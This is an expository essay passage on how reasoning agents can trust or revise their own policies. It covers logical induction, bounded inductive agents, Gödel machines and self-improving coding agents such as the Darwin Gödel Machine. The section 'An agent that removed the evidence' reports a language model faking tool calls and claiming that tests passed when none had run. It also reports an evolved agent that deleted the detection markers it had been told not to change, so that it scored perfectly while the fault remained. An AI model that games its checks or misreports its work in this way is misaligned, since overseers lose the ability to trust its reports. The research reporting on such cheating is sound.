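$$\mathbb{E}_n\big[\mathbf{1}(\phi_n)\cdot I_n\big] \;\gtrsim_n\; p_n\,\mathbb{E}_n\big[I_n\big], \qquad I_n = \mathrm{Ind}_{\delta_n}\big(\mathbb{P}_{f(n)}(\phi_n) > p_n\big)$$

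Here E<sub>n</sub> is the agent's expectation on day n, and **1**(φ<sub>n</sub>) is 1 if φ<sub>n</sub> is true and 0 if false. I<sub>n</sub> is 0 if the later probability isn't above p<sub>n</sub>, and rises smoothly to 1 over a narrow band of width δ<sub>n</sub> above p<sub>n</sub>. The sign ≳<sub>n</sub> means that any shortfall of the left side below the right shrinks to zero as n grows. Roughly, if the agent supposes that it will later give a sentence a probability above p, it gives that sentence a probability of at least about p now.

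Suppose the agent at the dam needs the result of a long calculation of the stress on the gates. It thinks there is a 50% chance that, after a week's thought, it will be more than 95% sure that the result is within the safe limit. According to the theorem, it should now assign a probability of at least about 0.95 × 0.5 = 47.5% to both being that sure in a week and being right. It doesn't have to predict its conclusion or the reasoning behind it, so this is an example of the Vingean reflection that MIRI's researchers wanted.

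The traders enforce this trust. If sentences that the agent later priced above 95 cents were true only 80% of the time, a trader could sell them at that price and gain an average of at least 15 cents a share. The inductor can't keep overpricing sentences this way, and it also can't keep expecting its later beliefs to be mistaken when they aren't.

Löb's theorem doesn't block this kind of trust, because its proof assumes complete trust in the proof system, even for a sentence that refers to its own provability. The inductor's trust is only approximate and allows for such sentences. Let φ be "my later probability for φ will be below 50%". If the agent supposes that its later probability will be 50% or more, then φ is false and the agent should give it almost no chance, but an exact rule of self-trust would require at least 50%. The smooth band in the self-trust theorem removes this conflict,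 because the agent can't tell on which side of 50% its later probability will fall. If it supposes only that this probability will be extremely close to 50%, it assigns φ a probability of about 50%.

The forum post *escaping the loebian obstacle* describes logical induction as a vast expansion of earlier attempts to avoid Löb's theorem through probability. The theorem still applies to PA itself, so the agent gains no proof that PA is sound. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017) write in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* that inductors "place strong trust in their own reasoning process", but the basis for that trust is narrower than the phrase might suggest. The inequality holds in the limit and doesn't specify when the shortfall will become small.

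### The fixed point of going meta

Demski told nostalgebraist that logical induction takes the fixed point of going meta, so an agent that uses it doesn't need to analyze its heuristics any further. The business that reviewed its projects and its review process, but not its reviews of the review process, illustrates this. In a market, someone who thinks a project will fail can bet against it. Someone who thinks the reviewers are too optimistic can bet against every project they praise, and someone who disagrees with that criticism can take the other side. These are all the same kind of bet, and prices respond to whoever is right. A new level of criticism therefore adds another trader and needs no new procedure above the market.

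This is a good answer to the regress for an agent that can run the algorithm. If an efficient method of criticizing heuristics could improve the agent's beliefs forever, some trader would use it to exploit the market. But the agent gets this result by eventually trying every efficient heuristic, and by any given day it has tried only finitely many. An agent short of time would have to decide which traders to run first, how much money to give each and when to stop looking for better prices. Garrabrant and colleagues acknowledge that their algorithm doesn't decide what to reason about.

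Demski concedes that logical induction needs more computation than a real agent has, which considerably limits his claim. The fixed point shows that an agent needn't go through endless levels of reasoning about its own reasoning. But to run the algorithm with limited resources, the agent has to shorten it, and the theory doesn't cover the choices this involves.

One defender of logical induction argued that faster versions may exist. Finding the neural network that best fits a set of data is NP-hard, yet engineers train networks successfully with gradient descent, which makes many small improvements, and nobody fully understands why it works. Logical induction might likewise have an efficient counterpart for a large natural class of problems. The defender added that simple traders are likely to be the most useful, so a search that starts with them is not arbitrary. This is plausible, but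 nobody has found an efficient counterpart, and the existing theorems would not automatically apply to one.

### Hypotheses that have to keep their promises

A logical inductor has beliefs but doesn't choose actions. If we add a rule that picks the action with the highest expected value, the agent has to judge actions it won't take, which was the difficulty in the five-and-ten problem. *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) describes an agent that doesn't have to judge what untaken actions would have earned. This "boundedly rational inductive agent", or BRIA, learns only from the rewards it receives.

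The agent faces an endless series of decision problems. In round t it chooses one of a finite set of options, estimates its reward as e<sub>t</sub>, and receives a reward r<sub>t</sub> between 0 and 1. It has a list of hypotheses, each of which recommends an option in every round and promises a certain reward. A BRIA must satisfy two conditions. First, its estimates can't exceed its rewards on average in the long run:

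$$\limsup_{T\to\infty} \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} (e_t - r_t) \le 0$$

The second condition applies to any hypothesis h that promises more than the agent's own estimate in infinitely many rounds. The agent may go on rejecting h only if it has tested h by following its recommendations, and h has broken its promises badly enough. If M is the set of test rounds and h<sub>t</sub> is the reward promised in round t, the record

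$$\ell_T(h) = \sum_{t \in M,\; t \le T} (r_t - h_t)$$

must fall without limit over the rounds in which the agent rejects h. One test can lower the record by at most 1, so the agent must test h infinitely often.

Oesterheld and colleagues apply this to a problem in which no agent can both know every logical truth and always take the better option. One option always pays 0.5. The other pays 1 if the agent's program chooses the first option on this very problem, and nothing otherwise. An agent that knew every logical truth would know what its program will choose. If it knows it will choose the first option, it also knows the second pays 1, so it will choose the second instead, contradicting what it knew. If it knows it will choose the second, it also knows the second pays nothing, so it will choose the first, which is again a contradiction.

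A BRIA can face this problem repeatedly without contradiction. The hypothesis "take the first option and expect 0.5" always predicts the reward correctly, so its record stays at 0 and the agent can reject it only finitely often. After the last rejection, the agent's estimate must always be at least 0.5. Its estimates can't exceed its rewards on average, so its average reward must also be at least 0.5. The second option gives no reward whenever the agent takes it, so the agent has to take the first in almost every round. The record of the hypothesis "take the second option and expect 1" falls by 1 in every test. If the agent tested it in rounds 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, it would run 20 tests in a million rounds, which would reduce its total reward by 10.

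The same approach answers the problem of Savage's bettor. Suppose the agent repeatedly chooses between a known sum and a bet that pays 1 if a remote binary digit of π is 1. If nothing the agent can compute predicts these digits better than chance, it learns to bet when the known sum is below 0.5 and to take the sum when it is above 0.5, though it may choose differently at first.

Oesterheld and colleagues don't ask the agent to minimize regret, because an agent with less regret can earn less. In one of their examples, p is the probability that the agent chooses the first of two options. The first option pays 0.25 + 0.5p, and the second pays 0.25p more than the first. Always choosing the first option earns 0.75 but has a regret of 0.25, since the second would have paid 1. Always choosing the second has no regret but earns only 0.25.

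### An auction among hypotheses

Oesterheld and colleagues build a BRIA by holding an auction in every round. Each hypothesis has some wealth and bids the reward it promises, or all its wealth if it has less than that. The highest bidder chooses the agent's action, pays its bid and keeps the reward. The winning bid is also the agent's estimate of its reward. Every hypothesis receives a small allowance in each round, so even one that has lost everything eventually gets another test. In their example, hypothesis i receives 1/(n·i<sup>2</sup>) in round n.

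Suppose the hypothesis that recommends the safe 0.5 is first on the list and the one that promises 1 is second. After the first round, the second hypothesis must bid at least 0.5 to win the auction, and it loses its whole bid whenever it wins. Its allowance over a million rounds totals about 3.6, so it can win at most seven more times. With the infinite list of hypotheses all bidding, the agent's estimates can exceed its rewards by at most about 24 in total over those million rounds.

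But a good hypothesis can wait a long time for its first test. Suppose the first hypothesis reliably earns 0.5 and the tenth would reliably earn 0.9. The tenth must save more than 0.5 before it can win, which takes about 3 × 10<sup>21</sup> rounds under this schedule of allowances. At a million decisions a second, the agent would make the worse choice for some 90 million years. If the schedule used √n instead of n, the tenth hypothesis would win after about 660 rounds, but the limit on the agent's total overestimation in a million rounds would rise from about 24 to about 3,300. Both schedules satisfy the theory, and it gives no rule for choosing between them. The schedule and the order of the list therefore belong to the agent's boundary.

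A BRIA needs much less computation than a logical inductor. If each hypothesis takes time of order g(t) in round t, Oesterheld and colleagues can build an agent that takes time of order g(t)·q(t), where q can be any easily computed function that grows without limit, however slowly. The agent adds hypotheses to the auction gradually, so a slower-growing q reduces the overhead but also means that the agent considers fewer hypotheses by any given round. If q(t) were log(log(t)), for example, it would be about 2.6 in the millionth round, and the agent would be running only two or three hypotheses.

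The overhead can't disappear entirely. If a BRIA were as quick to compute as its hypotheses, one hypothesis could compute the agent's choice, recommend something else and promise a reward of 1. It would promise more than the agent's estimate in infinitely many rounds, but the agent would never follow its recommendation, so it would never test the hypothesis and would fail the second condition. The searching rule is again outside the class it searches, though now it needs only very slightly more computation.

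Russell and Subramanian's best program for a machine has no such overhead, but Oesterheld and colleagues say that finding it is generally hard. A BRIA is easier to design because it only has to behave well in the limit.

### Games between such agents

When two BRIAs repeatedly play a game against each other, each learns to earn at least the amount it could guarantee itself with a single fixed action. Conversely, Oesterheld and colleagues also prove that for any pattern of joint play that gives both players more than this amount, there are two BRIAs whose behavior settles arbitrarily close to that pattern.

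In a prisoner's dilemma, for example, each player might get 0.6 if both cooperate and 0.2 if both defect, while a player who defects alone gets 1 and the other gets nothing. Defecting guarantees at least 0.2, and mutual cooperation gives each player more than that, so it is one of the patterns BRIAs can learn. Players who minimize ordinary regret always end up defecting. A BRIA tries to maximize only its reward in the current round, so fear of later punishment doesn't explain the difference.

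The proof works because the two agents coordinate their tests. Suppose one agent has a hypothesis that recommends defecting and promises a reward of 0.9. Whenever that agent tests it, the other agent defects too, so the test earns only 0.2 and the hypothesis's record falls by 0.7. The agent can therefore reject it forever. If the other agent had kept cooperating during the tests, defecting would have earned 1, more than the hypothesis promised, and cooperation would have broken down. The theorem shows that BRIAs can cooperate, but two agents that schedule their tests independently are not guaranteed to do so.

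### The long run and the fatal mistake

All these guarantees justify an agent's policy only in the long run, and only against heuristics or hypotheses from a class of strategies that require less computation than the agent itself. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that changing a logical inductor's prices on finitely many days leaves it a logical inductor. It could set every price at random for its first million days and still meet the criterion, so on day 500,000 the agent could not defend a belief by pointing out that it meets the criterion.

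The guarantees also assume that the agent survives to learn from its mistakes. In the market, an agent can lose any finite amount and continue trading. In a dangerous world, testing can kill a BRIA, which has to test every hypothesis that keeps promising more than the agent expects. Suppose a hypothesis recommends eating some red berries and promises a reward of 1, and each meal has a 1% chance of killing the agent. The agent has a 37% chance of surviving 100 tests, and it will almost certainly die eventually if the hypothesis keeps promising more than the agent expects.

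This agent would still be rational by the theory's standard. Once the agent is dead, every option yields no reward, so a low estimate is accurate and any hypothesis that predicts more is wrong. The agent could exclude hypotheses that recommend the berries from its list, but only if it already knew about the danger, and the theory doesn't provide that knowledge.

Demski accepts that we can conclude little about single decisions from learning theories. In an exchange with another researcher, he argued that an agent that can't work out all the consequences of its beliefs can't be expected to get any one decision right, on almost any definition of "right". We can only expect it to improve over time, as long as nothing kills it. Even an agent that understands its situation may not yet have learned how to respond to it.

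The other researcher replied with the example of a cat. A cat plainly acts on goals, but it can learn only so much in one lifetime and never approaches ideal behavior. People understood much about what cats want long before they knew about evolution, so a theory of single, limited decisions might have to come first. Demski answered that cats don't get everything right on the first try either, but he admitted that a theory about the limit tends to avoid finite problems. He also said he would like guarantees against catastrophic mistakes.

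Demski is probably right about how much anyone can expect of a limited agent. Under his standard, the agent can defend itself by pointing to errors it has corrected and to the procedure that corrected them. But this defense supports the procedure more than any particular decision, and it is weakest for decisions like opening the gates of a dam, where the agent may not get a second chance.

### Arguments that a later argument can overturn

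Another way to reason without proof is to judge arguments that fall short of it. Mathematicians often estimate things they can't prove by assuming that two facts are unrelated until someone finds a connection. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (Christiano, Neyman and Xu, 2022) illustrates this with twin primes, pairs of primes that differ by 2. A random number x up to N is prime with probability about 1/ln N. If whether x is prime is independent of whether x + 2 is, both are prime with probability about 1/(ln N)<sup>2</sup>, which gives about 5,200 pairs below a million.

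A later argument can change the estimate. If x is a prime above 2, then x + 2 is odd and therefore twice as likely to be prime as a random number. With all the known corrections, the estimate rises by about 30%. The same method would also predict about 5,200 pairs of primes that differ by 1, until someone noticed that one number in each pair is even, which leaves 2 and 3 as the only such pair.

Christiano and colleagues want an efficient program, called a heuristic estimator, that makes such judgments in general. A proof checker takes a statement and a supposed proof, and returns no verdict on the statement unless the proof is valid. A heuristic estimator would take a statement and any set of arguments and always return a best guess, which it would revise if given a new argument. Unlike a logical inductor, it would evaluate the arguments themselves and would not need to learn from a long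 series of similar cases.

Such an estimator might be able to trust itself without running into Löb's theorem. It could presume only that its errors average out to zero unless an argument shows otherwise, rather than assert its own soundness. Suppose it assigns 40% to the sentence "given the arguments so far, the estimator will give this sentence a probability below 50%". The sentence is then true. Running the estimator shows this, and the run is a new argument that lets the estimator raise its answer to 100%. The sentence stays true because it concerns only the earlier answer. The estimator has corrected a mistake, which a proof system can't do because it can't withdraw a theorem.

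Nobody can test this proposal yet, because no suitable estimator exists. Christiano and colleagues list six properties that one should have, but they know of no estimator that has them all. For example, its estimates should add up correctly, and irrelevant or repeated arguments should not change them. One simple candidate takes the midpoint between the proven lower and upper bounds. If two unknown quantities can each be 0 or 1, this candidate gives each of the four possible combinations a probability of one half, so the probabilities add up to 2 instead of 1.

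Christiano and colleagues expect that a valid argument will sometimes move even a good estimator's estimate further from the truth, for instance if it reveals one correlation while another that would cancel it remains unnoticed. An agent would therefore sometimes be wrong to trust its later estimates simply because they took more arguments into account.

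## Programs that rewrite themselves: from proof to testing

A logical inductor learns which traders to rely on, and a BRIA learns which hypotheses to follow, but neither changes its own learning algorithm. In *Gödel Machines*, Jürgen Schmidhuber (2003) designed a program that can replace any part of itself, including the part that decides on replacements. It makes a change only after proving that the change is worthwhile.

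### Waiting for a proof

A Gödel machine has a single life of T time steps. Its initial software contains a solver, which deals with the world, and a proof searcher, which looks for better software. The two share the machine's time. The solver can be any existing learning method, even a poor one. At every moment the machine's utility is the total reward it expects from then on:

$$u = \mathbb{E}_\mu\Big[\sum_{\tau = \text{now}}^{T} r(\tau)\Big]$$

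Here r(τ) is the reward at step τ, and μ is the probability distribution that governs the environment, which the machine may know only in part. The machine earns no reward while it works on proofs, so u takes that time into account.

The searcher reasons from axioms about the hardware, the environment, the rewards and the running costs, along with ordinary mathematics and probability theory. The axioms also include the text of the initial program, which a program can contain in the same way as a quine. The search then works as follows:

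1. The searcher runs many small programs that write proofs, and gives more time to the shorter ones. Each can also write a candidate replacement for the machine's software.
2. It looks for a proof that, at some specific time t<sub>1</sub> in the near future, u will be higher if the machine switches to the replacement than if it keeps its present software.
3. If it finds one, the machine checks that it can still switch by t<sub>1</sub>. It then hands control to the replacement, which may overwrite everything, including the searcher.

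Schmidhuber's global optimality theorem states that any such switch has a higher utility than waiting for the searcher to find a different replacement. The proof is that if the machine keeps its present software, it also keeps searching, so the value of keeping it includes every replacement it might find later. If waiting for one of those were better, the inequality in step 2 would be false. Schmidhuber adds that all levels of self-improvement, including improving how the machine improves, collapse into one, because the proof covers a change's effects on every later change.

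This optimality is relative to the utility function, the axioms and the initial searcher. Under the theorem, a switch is optimal even if a much better program may exist that this searcher would never find. The theorem also applies only when the machine switches. A machine that never finds a proof runs its first solver for its whole lifetime, however bad that solver is. Although Schmidhuber assumes only that the axioms are consistent, they also have to be true, like the axioms that described the dam.

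### Why useful rewrites are hard to prove

Suppose the machine has 100 hours left and earns 1 unit of reward an hour. A replacement would earn 2 an hour, or 200 in total, but would stop searching for better programs. If the present searcher would need ten more hours to find a program that earns 5 an hour, waiting would earn 10 + 90 × 5 = 460. To justify switching now, the machine has to prove that its searcher won't find such a program, which is a claim about its own future proofs.

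Changes that leave the proof search running can be easier to justify. Schmidhuber gives the example of doubling the speed of one of the searcher's subroutines, which is clearly worth the brief time it takes if the machine will run for a long time. But if the new program will also act on proofs, the machine may run into the Löbian obstacle when it tries to show that those proofs are reliable.

Finding a proof can also take far too long. Suppose the programs that write proofs are built from a set of 64 possible instructions, and the one the machine needs is ten instructions long and finishes in 1,000 steps. The searcher divides a program's share of time by 64 for each instruction it contains, so this program gets about one step in 10<sup>18</sup>. Completing it could take around 10<sup>21</sup> steps, which is more than 30,000 years at a billion steps a second.

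Schmidhuber accepts that the machine must ignore improvements it can't prove. He says this shouldn't worry us, because humans can't do much without a proof either. That is hard to accept, because people constantly improve their methods using evidence that falls well short of proof.

He says one of the simplest changes the machine could make is to how it divides its time between the solver and the searcher. If it splits its last 100 hours evenly and earns 1 unit for each hour of solving, it earns 50 units. Cutting the search to ten hours would raise that to 90, unless the 40 lost hours of search would have found something worth more than the 40 extra units. This is the question from nostalgebraist's parable, and the machine can act on an answer only if it proves it. Until then it uses the split its designer chose, so the split belongs to its boundary, even though nothing prevents the machine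 from changing it.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Schmidhuber's earlier success-story algorithm, from the 1990s, relied on evidence. It let a program modify itself and periodically undid changes that had not led to faster rewards. He considered the Gödel machine much more powerful in theory, partly because fully testing any policy would take up the machine's only lifetime.

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, went back to testing, because they consider it impossible in practice to prove that most changes help. Their system, the DGM, begins with a single coding agent, a Python program through which a language model runs commands and edits files. It keeps an archive of agents and repeats a cycle:

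1. It picks a parent from the archive at random, favoring agents with high scores and few offspring. An agent that solves a fraction a of its tasks and has n working children gets the weight 1/(1 + e<sup>−10(a − 0.5)</sup>) × 1/(1 + n).
2. Another language model, o1, reads the record of a task the parent failed and proposes one general improvement.
3. The parent writes this improvement into a copy of its own code.
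4. The new agent attempts ten coding tasks. If it can still edit code, it joins the archive, even if it is worse than its parent. Promising agents attempt more tasks, up to 200 in all.

An agent that solves 50% of its tasks and has four children gets a weight of 0.10. One that solves only 30% but has no children gets 0.12, so the DGM is slightly more likely to choose the weaker agent. This lets it follow lines of descent in which performance falls before it improves. Performance fell this way twice in the ancestry of its best agent.

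Zhang, Hu and colleagues tested their agents on SWE-bench Verified, which consists of real problems from Python projects, and Polyglot, which has exercises in several programming languages. After 80 cycles, the share of SWE-bench tasks solved had risen from 20.0% to 50.0%. On the 50 Polyglot tasks used during the search, it rose from 14.0% to 38.0%, but on the full Polyglot benchmark it rose only from 14.2% to 30.7%. Some of this gap is expected, because the agent that scored best out of many on 50 tasks was probably lucky on those tasks.

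They also removed parts of the system to see what each contributed:

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot (50 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Full DGM | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Original agent makes every edit | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| Only the latest working agent kept | 23.0% | 14.0% |
| Best agent always the parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |

The Polyglot score didn't improve when the system kept only the latest agent. The second row supports the claim that better agents also make better edits. But the comparison holds only the number of cycles constant, and spending differed. A full run on SWE-bench cost about $22,000, while the versions in the second and third rows cost about $10,000 each.

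The changes were ordinary engineering, such as letting the agent view part of a file or make several attempts at a task. Some carried over to other settings. The agent developed on SWE-bench scored 28.9% on Polyglot, twice the original agent's score. But when Zhang, Hu and colleagues gave the agent developed on Polyglot a different language model, its advantage over the original shrank to just over one percentage point.

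SWE-bench Verified is now considered less reliable. The research organization Epoch AI rated it "Flawed" in September 2026, on its page *SWE-bench Verified*. Earlier that year, OpenAI audited 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% had tests that reject correct solutions. It also found that leading models had been trained on some of the benchmark's problems. The DGM used the same language model throughout, so memorized solutions alone can't explain the rise from 20% to 50%, though better tools may have helped the model use solutions it had memorized.

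*From 0-to-1 to 1-to-N* (2026) reanalyzes the published figures without rerunning the system. It concludes that they show that limited recursive self-design is feasible, but not that it can continue indefinitely. The DGM never changes its language models, the step in which o1 proposes improvements, the benchmark, or the rules for choosing parents and keeping agents. Zhang, Hu and colleagues say that evolving those rules too might take exponentially more computation.

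The DGM also depends on people to make its tests harmless. Only 51.3% of the agents it generated on SWE-bench could still edit code. The rest did no damage, because the archive kept their parents and each trial ran in isolation. An agent that edited its only copy would have had about an even chance of disabling itself with each edit.

### An agent that removed the evidence

In a separate experiment, Zhang, Hu and colleagues tried to use the DGM to fix a fault in Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the language model behind their agents. When given a very long input, the model sometimes wrote a made-up tool call and results instead of using the tool. In one case it wrote that all tests had passed when it had run none.

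To detect imitated tool use, the researchers had the program add special markers to its record whenever it really used a tool. If the same markers appeared in the model's own text, the model was imitating tool use. The highest possible score was 2. One agent scored 1.67 by making real progress on the problem. Another scored 2 after only two modifications, one of which removed the markers despite instructions not to change them. The fault was still there, but the detector could no longer find it.

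The agents could not see the checking code, and Zhang, Hu and colleagues report that this kind of cheating was more frequent when agents could see it. The researchers found no cheating in the main experiments, although o1 could read the private tests for the failed task when it proposed an improvement. In the marker experiment they caught the cheating by reading the agent's changes, whereas a system that relied on the score alone would have kept the cheating agent as its best.

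### High scores and productive descendants

The DGM relies on the assumption that agents that are better at coding tasks are also better at improving themselves. *Huxley-Gödel Machine* (Wang, Piękos and colleagues, 2026) tested this by comparing agents' scores with the best results among their descendants. For the DGM, the correlation was 0.29 on 60 SWE-bench tasks and 0.38 on Polyglot. For SICA, a similar system, it was 0.44 on SWE-bench and 0.27 on Polyglot. A good score is therefore a weak sign that an agent is worth building on.

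The Huxley-Gödel Machine (HGM) scores an agent by its clade, meaning the agent and all its descendants. The score is the share of attempted tasks that the whole clade passed. Suppose agent A passed 6 of 10 tasks and its descendants passed 10 of 40, while agent B passed 4 of 10 and its descendants passed 24 of 40. A did better than B on its own tasks, but A's clade passed only 32% and B's passed 56%, so the HGM would be more likely to modify B. This measure correlated with later success at 0.78 on SWE-bench and 0.63 on Polyglot.

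Wang and colleagues prove that a system that knew the true long-term value of every clade could make the same choices as a Gödel machine. But they assume that finding proofs takes no time, every modification uses one unit of the budget, only the final agent matters, and trials can be repeated without consequences. These assumptions remove most of what made the problem hard for the agent in nostalgebraist's parable.

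In a comparison that gave each system 800 task attempts, the HGM's best agent solved 34 of the 60 SWE-bench tasks (56.7%), against 32 (53.3%) for the DGM and 30 (50.0%) for SICA. These differences are small, but the HGM clearly used less computation than the DGM, with 517 processor-hours against 1,231. On the full SWE-bench Verified, with ten times as many attempts, the HGM raised its starting agent's score from 53.2% to 61.4%. On problems from a related benchmark that the search had not used, the improved agent solved 40.1% and the starting agent 34.8%.

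The HGM has an explicit rule for dividing its effort between creating agents and testing them. It creates a new agent whenever

$$N^{0.6} \ge m$$

where N is the number of task attempts so far and m is the number of agents. After 800 attempts it has about 55 agents. With an exponent of 0.5 it would have about 28, and with 0.7 about 108. Wang and colleagues chose the exponent, and the HGM never tests it. The HGM also never tests its benchmark, its language models or its rule for scoring clades.

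### Limiting the risk of a bad change

An agent that tests many changes will eventually accept a useless one by luck. If each of 80 useless changes has a 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes is 98%. In *Statistical Gödel Machines*, Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025) fix the total risk in advance. Their system can propose changes by any method, but each change has to pass a separate confirmation test, which uses up part of an error budget. If the budget is 5%, the chance of ever accepting a change that isn't an improvement is at most 5%, however long the process continues.

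*Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (2026) reuses their schedule for spending the budget. If δ<sub>0</sub> is the whole budget, the kth test gets

$$\delta_k = \frac{\delta_0}{Z\,k\,\log^2(k+1)}$$

where the constant Z makes the shares add up to δ<sub>0</sub>. From a budget of 5%, the first test gets about 3%, the tenth 0.03% and the hundredth 0.0007%. Later changes therefore need stronger evidence. With a simple, cautious test, an observed gain of five percentage points would need about 2,800 task attempts to pass the first time and about 9,500 the hundredth time. Wu and colleagues acknowledge the trade-off: fewer bad changes mean more missed improvements or more testing.

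The guarantee requires each test to remain valid given everything that happened before it, which is doubtful if the agent has been adapting to the same tasks. It also covers only the specified measure of success. The agent that removed the markers would have passed such a test, because its score did go up.

*Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* considers a harder case, in which the agent proposing changes may learn to exploit any weakness in the tests, and each accepted change alters the conditions for judging the next. A fixed language model adjusts the program around it, including its own step budget and how long it can go before it must make an edit. Proofs support each statistical method individually, but the paper states that nobody has proved the combination safe.

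### Editing the improvement procedure

Some 2026 systems can change parts that the DGM kept fixed. *Hyperagents* (2026) points out that the DGM used a fixed, handmade procedure to generate instructions for its agents. The paper's version, the DGM-H, lets an agent edit the procedure it uses to propose and apply improvements. This also makes the method usable outside coding. In the original DGM, better performance led to better self-editing only because both were coding tasks.

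According to *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (2026), *Dream-RSI* instead improves its policy for exploring possible solutions by replaying simulations based on past discoveries, and leaves the coding agent unchanged. The Red Queen Gödel Machine, which Zhang and colleagues mention in their review of introspection, evolves its evaluators along with its agents. It does this in separate periods so that the standard doesn't constantly shift while agents are trying to meet it.

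Each of these systems makes a previously fixed part modifiable, but something else always stays fixed. If the evaluators evolve, for example, something still has to determine which ones survive. *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* gives a general reason for this. As long as the language models and other outside resources stay fixed, one unchanging program with access to them could simulate the whole process, including every edit to the improvement procedure. The system can become much faster or more skillful, but all its changes follow from the rules and resources it started with.

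### Working or improving

These results are good evidence that the accepted changes helped on the tasks the researchers measured, and weaker evidence that they would help on similar tasks. Whether the improvements were worth the cost of finding them depends on how much the agent will be used. Suppose each solved task is worth $50. The DGM's best agent solves 30 more tasks per hundred than the original, which adds $1,500 in value, so the $22,000 search would recover its cost after about 1,470 tasks, ignoring the better agents' higher running costs. An agent with only 500 tasks ahead of it would gain $7,500, less than the cost of the search, even though its measured improvement would be the same.

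The money may also have been better spent elsewhere. When Wang and colleagues ran the DGM's original agent with a newer language model, GPT-5 mini, it solved 40% of their 60 SWE-bench tasks before making any changes to itself. It had solved 20% with the older model. The two figures may not come from the same tasks, but they suggest that replacing the language model, the one part the agent couldn't edit, achieved much of what the DGM had achieved in two weeks of self-improvement.

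The HGM's lower use of computation is some evidence that it divides its effort better than the DGM. But Wang and colleagues also changed how the system chooses parents and ran more of its work in parallel, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the division. The researchers, not the HGM, made this comparison. To find out whether 55 agents was the right number for 800 attempts, the HGM would have to repeat the entire search with other exponents, and it would first need a way to decide how many of those searches to run.

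## What a policy's approval of itself is worth

Suppose an agent manages to review its whole policy, including how it divides its effort, and finds nothing better. It had to judge the policy by its own standards. The more easily a bad policy could have passed the same review, the less the agent's approval is worth.

### Methods that recommend their rivals

The philosopher David Lewis, in *Immodest Inductive Methods* (1971), studied this problem for inductive methods, which are systematic ways of turning evidence into degrees of belief. A method that can estimate a racehorse's speed can also estimate the accuracy of inductive methods, including its own. Anyone looking for the most accurate method must therefore use an inductive method to compare them, and each candidate may give a different answer. Lewis compares this to choosing among consumer magazines that each publish a ranking of consumer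 magazines.

Lewis calls a method immodest if, by its own estimate, it is at least as accurate as any of its rivals. He argues that nobody can consistently go on trusting a method that lacks this property. If method A estimates its own average error at 5 and method B's at 3, a person who trusts A should believe that B is more accurate and switch to it. If B in turn estimates a lower error for A, that person should switch back, and will never settle on either.

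He defines immodesty relative to a class of competing methods. For an agent with limited resources, that class should contain only methods the agent could run. Forecasters at a small weather station without a supercomputer can, without contradiction, rate a supercomputer's forecasts above their own and still use their own.

The requirement would be very useful if few methods met it. Lewis tried it on a family of methods that the philosopher Rudolf Carnap had described. To predict whether the next item will be of kind i, these methods take s real observations and add λ imaginary ones, spread evenly over the k possible kinds. If s<sub>i</sub> of the real observations were of kind i, the probability is

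$$C_\lambda = \frac{s_i + \lambda/k}{s + \lambda}$$

For example, if an urn holds red and white balls and the first ball drawn is red, the next ball has a 2/3 chance of being red when λ = 2. When λ = 0, there are no imaginary observations, so that chance is 1.

Lewis proved that, under Carnap's measure of accuracy, exactly one of these methods is immodest on any given evidence. But if the sample is empty or contains only one kind, that method is the one with λ = 0, which gives predictions with certainty after a single ball. Lewis thought this clearly unreasonable and preferred to give up Carnap's measure rather than the requirement. In 1972 a critic replied that an estimate of accuracy should ignore circumstances the evidence has already ruled out. With that change, every method in the family is immodest on any evidence, so the requirement eliminates none of them.

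Whether an agent rates its own policy best can depend on how it measures error. Suppose a forecaster believes there is a 70% chance of rain. If she announces 70%, she expects an average squared error of 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21. Announcing either 50% or 90% would give 0.25, and no other number does better than 70%. Under this measure, announcing the probability she believes always minimizes her expected error, so even a forecaster with foolish beliefs rates her own forecasts best. If she uses absolute error instead, announcing 70% gives 0.42 and announcing 100% gives 0.30, so she should prefer a rival who rounds every probability to 0% or 100%. The agent's choice of measure therefore determines how hard the test is, and that choice is part of the policy under review.

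Lewis also repeats a story about a fortune-teller who looked into her crystal ball to find out whether it was reliable, and the answer was yes. He concludes that immodesty is necessary but far from sufficient.

### A rule that its failures confirm

Anyone could refute the fortune-teller by checking her other predictions. A counter-inductivist, who expects the opposite of what has usually happened, is harder to refute. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Induction* gives his defense, which is that most of his predictions have failed, so by his own rule he should expect most of his future ones to succeed.

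Suppose a counter-inductivist has made 98 predictions and all were wrong. An ordinary reasoner might use Laplace's rule of succession, which adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record, and give the next prediction a 1% chance of being right. The counter-inductivist reverses this and gives it 99%, and each further failure makes him more confident. If all 98 predictions had come true, he would have given the next one a 1% chance and had reason to abandon his rule, so he approves of the rule only while it is failing.

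The usual defense of induction has the same form. Induction has worked in the past, so it will probably work in the future. Philosophers call both arguments rule-circular, because each uses a rule to show that the same rule is reliable. A premise-circular argument is worse, since it includes its conclusion among its premises.

Lipton (2000), in *Tracking Track Records*, offers a way to separate good self-assessments from bad ones. Suppose people argue that a thermometer is reliable because its past readings were accurate. If their only reason for thinking the readings were accurate is that they trust the thermometer, the argument is worthless, and Lipton calls it self-certification. If they checked the readings against other evidence, the argument can be a good one, because they would have noticed if the thermometer were unreliable. Lipton thinks the record of induction can support induction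 in this way, although it will not persuade anyone who refuses to use induction at all.

A critic could object that if induction were unreliable, we could learn nothing about the future from its record. Lipton answers that a bad record would at least have made us stop trusting induction, which is enough to make the test a real one. The counter-inductivist checks his predictions against what happened, so he is not self-certifying. But he would approve of his rule most strongly if it always failed, so his approval is not evidence that it works.

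An agent can apply this standard to itself by asking how often a bad policy would pass its own review. Suppose half of all policies are good and 99% of the good ones approve of themselves. If 90% of bad policies also approve of themselves, a favorable review raises the chance that a policy is good from 50% to only 52%. If 10% of bad policies do, the chance rises to 91%. The agent still has to estimate these figures, and it might estimate them as the counter-inductivist would.

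### A theory that advises its own replacement

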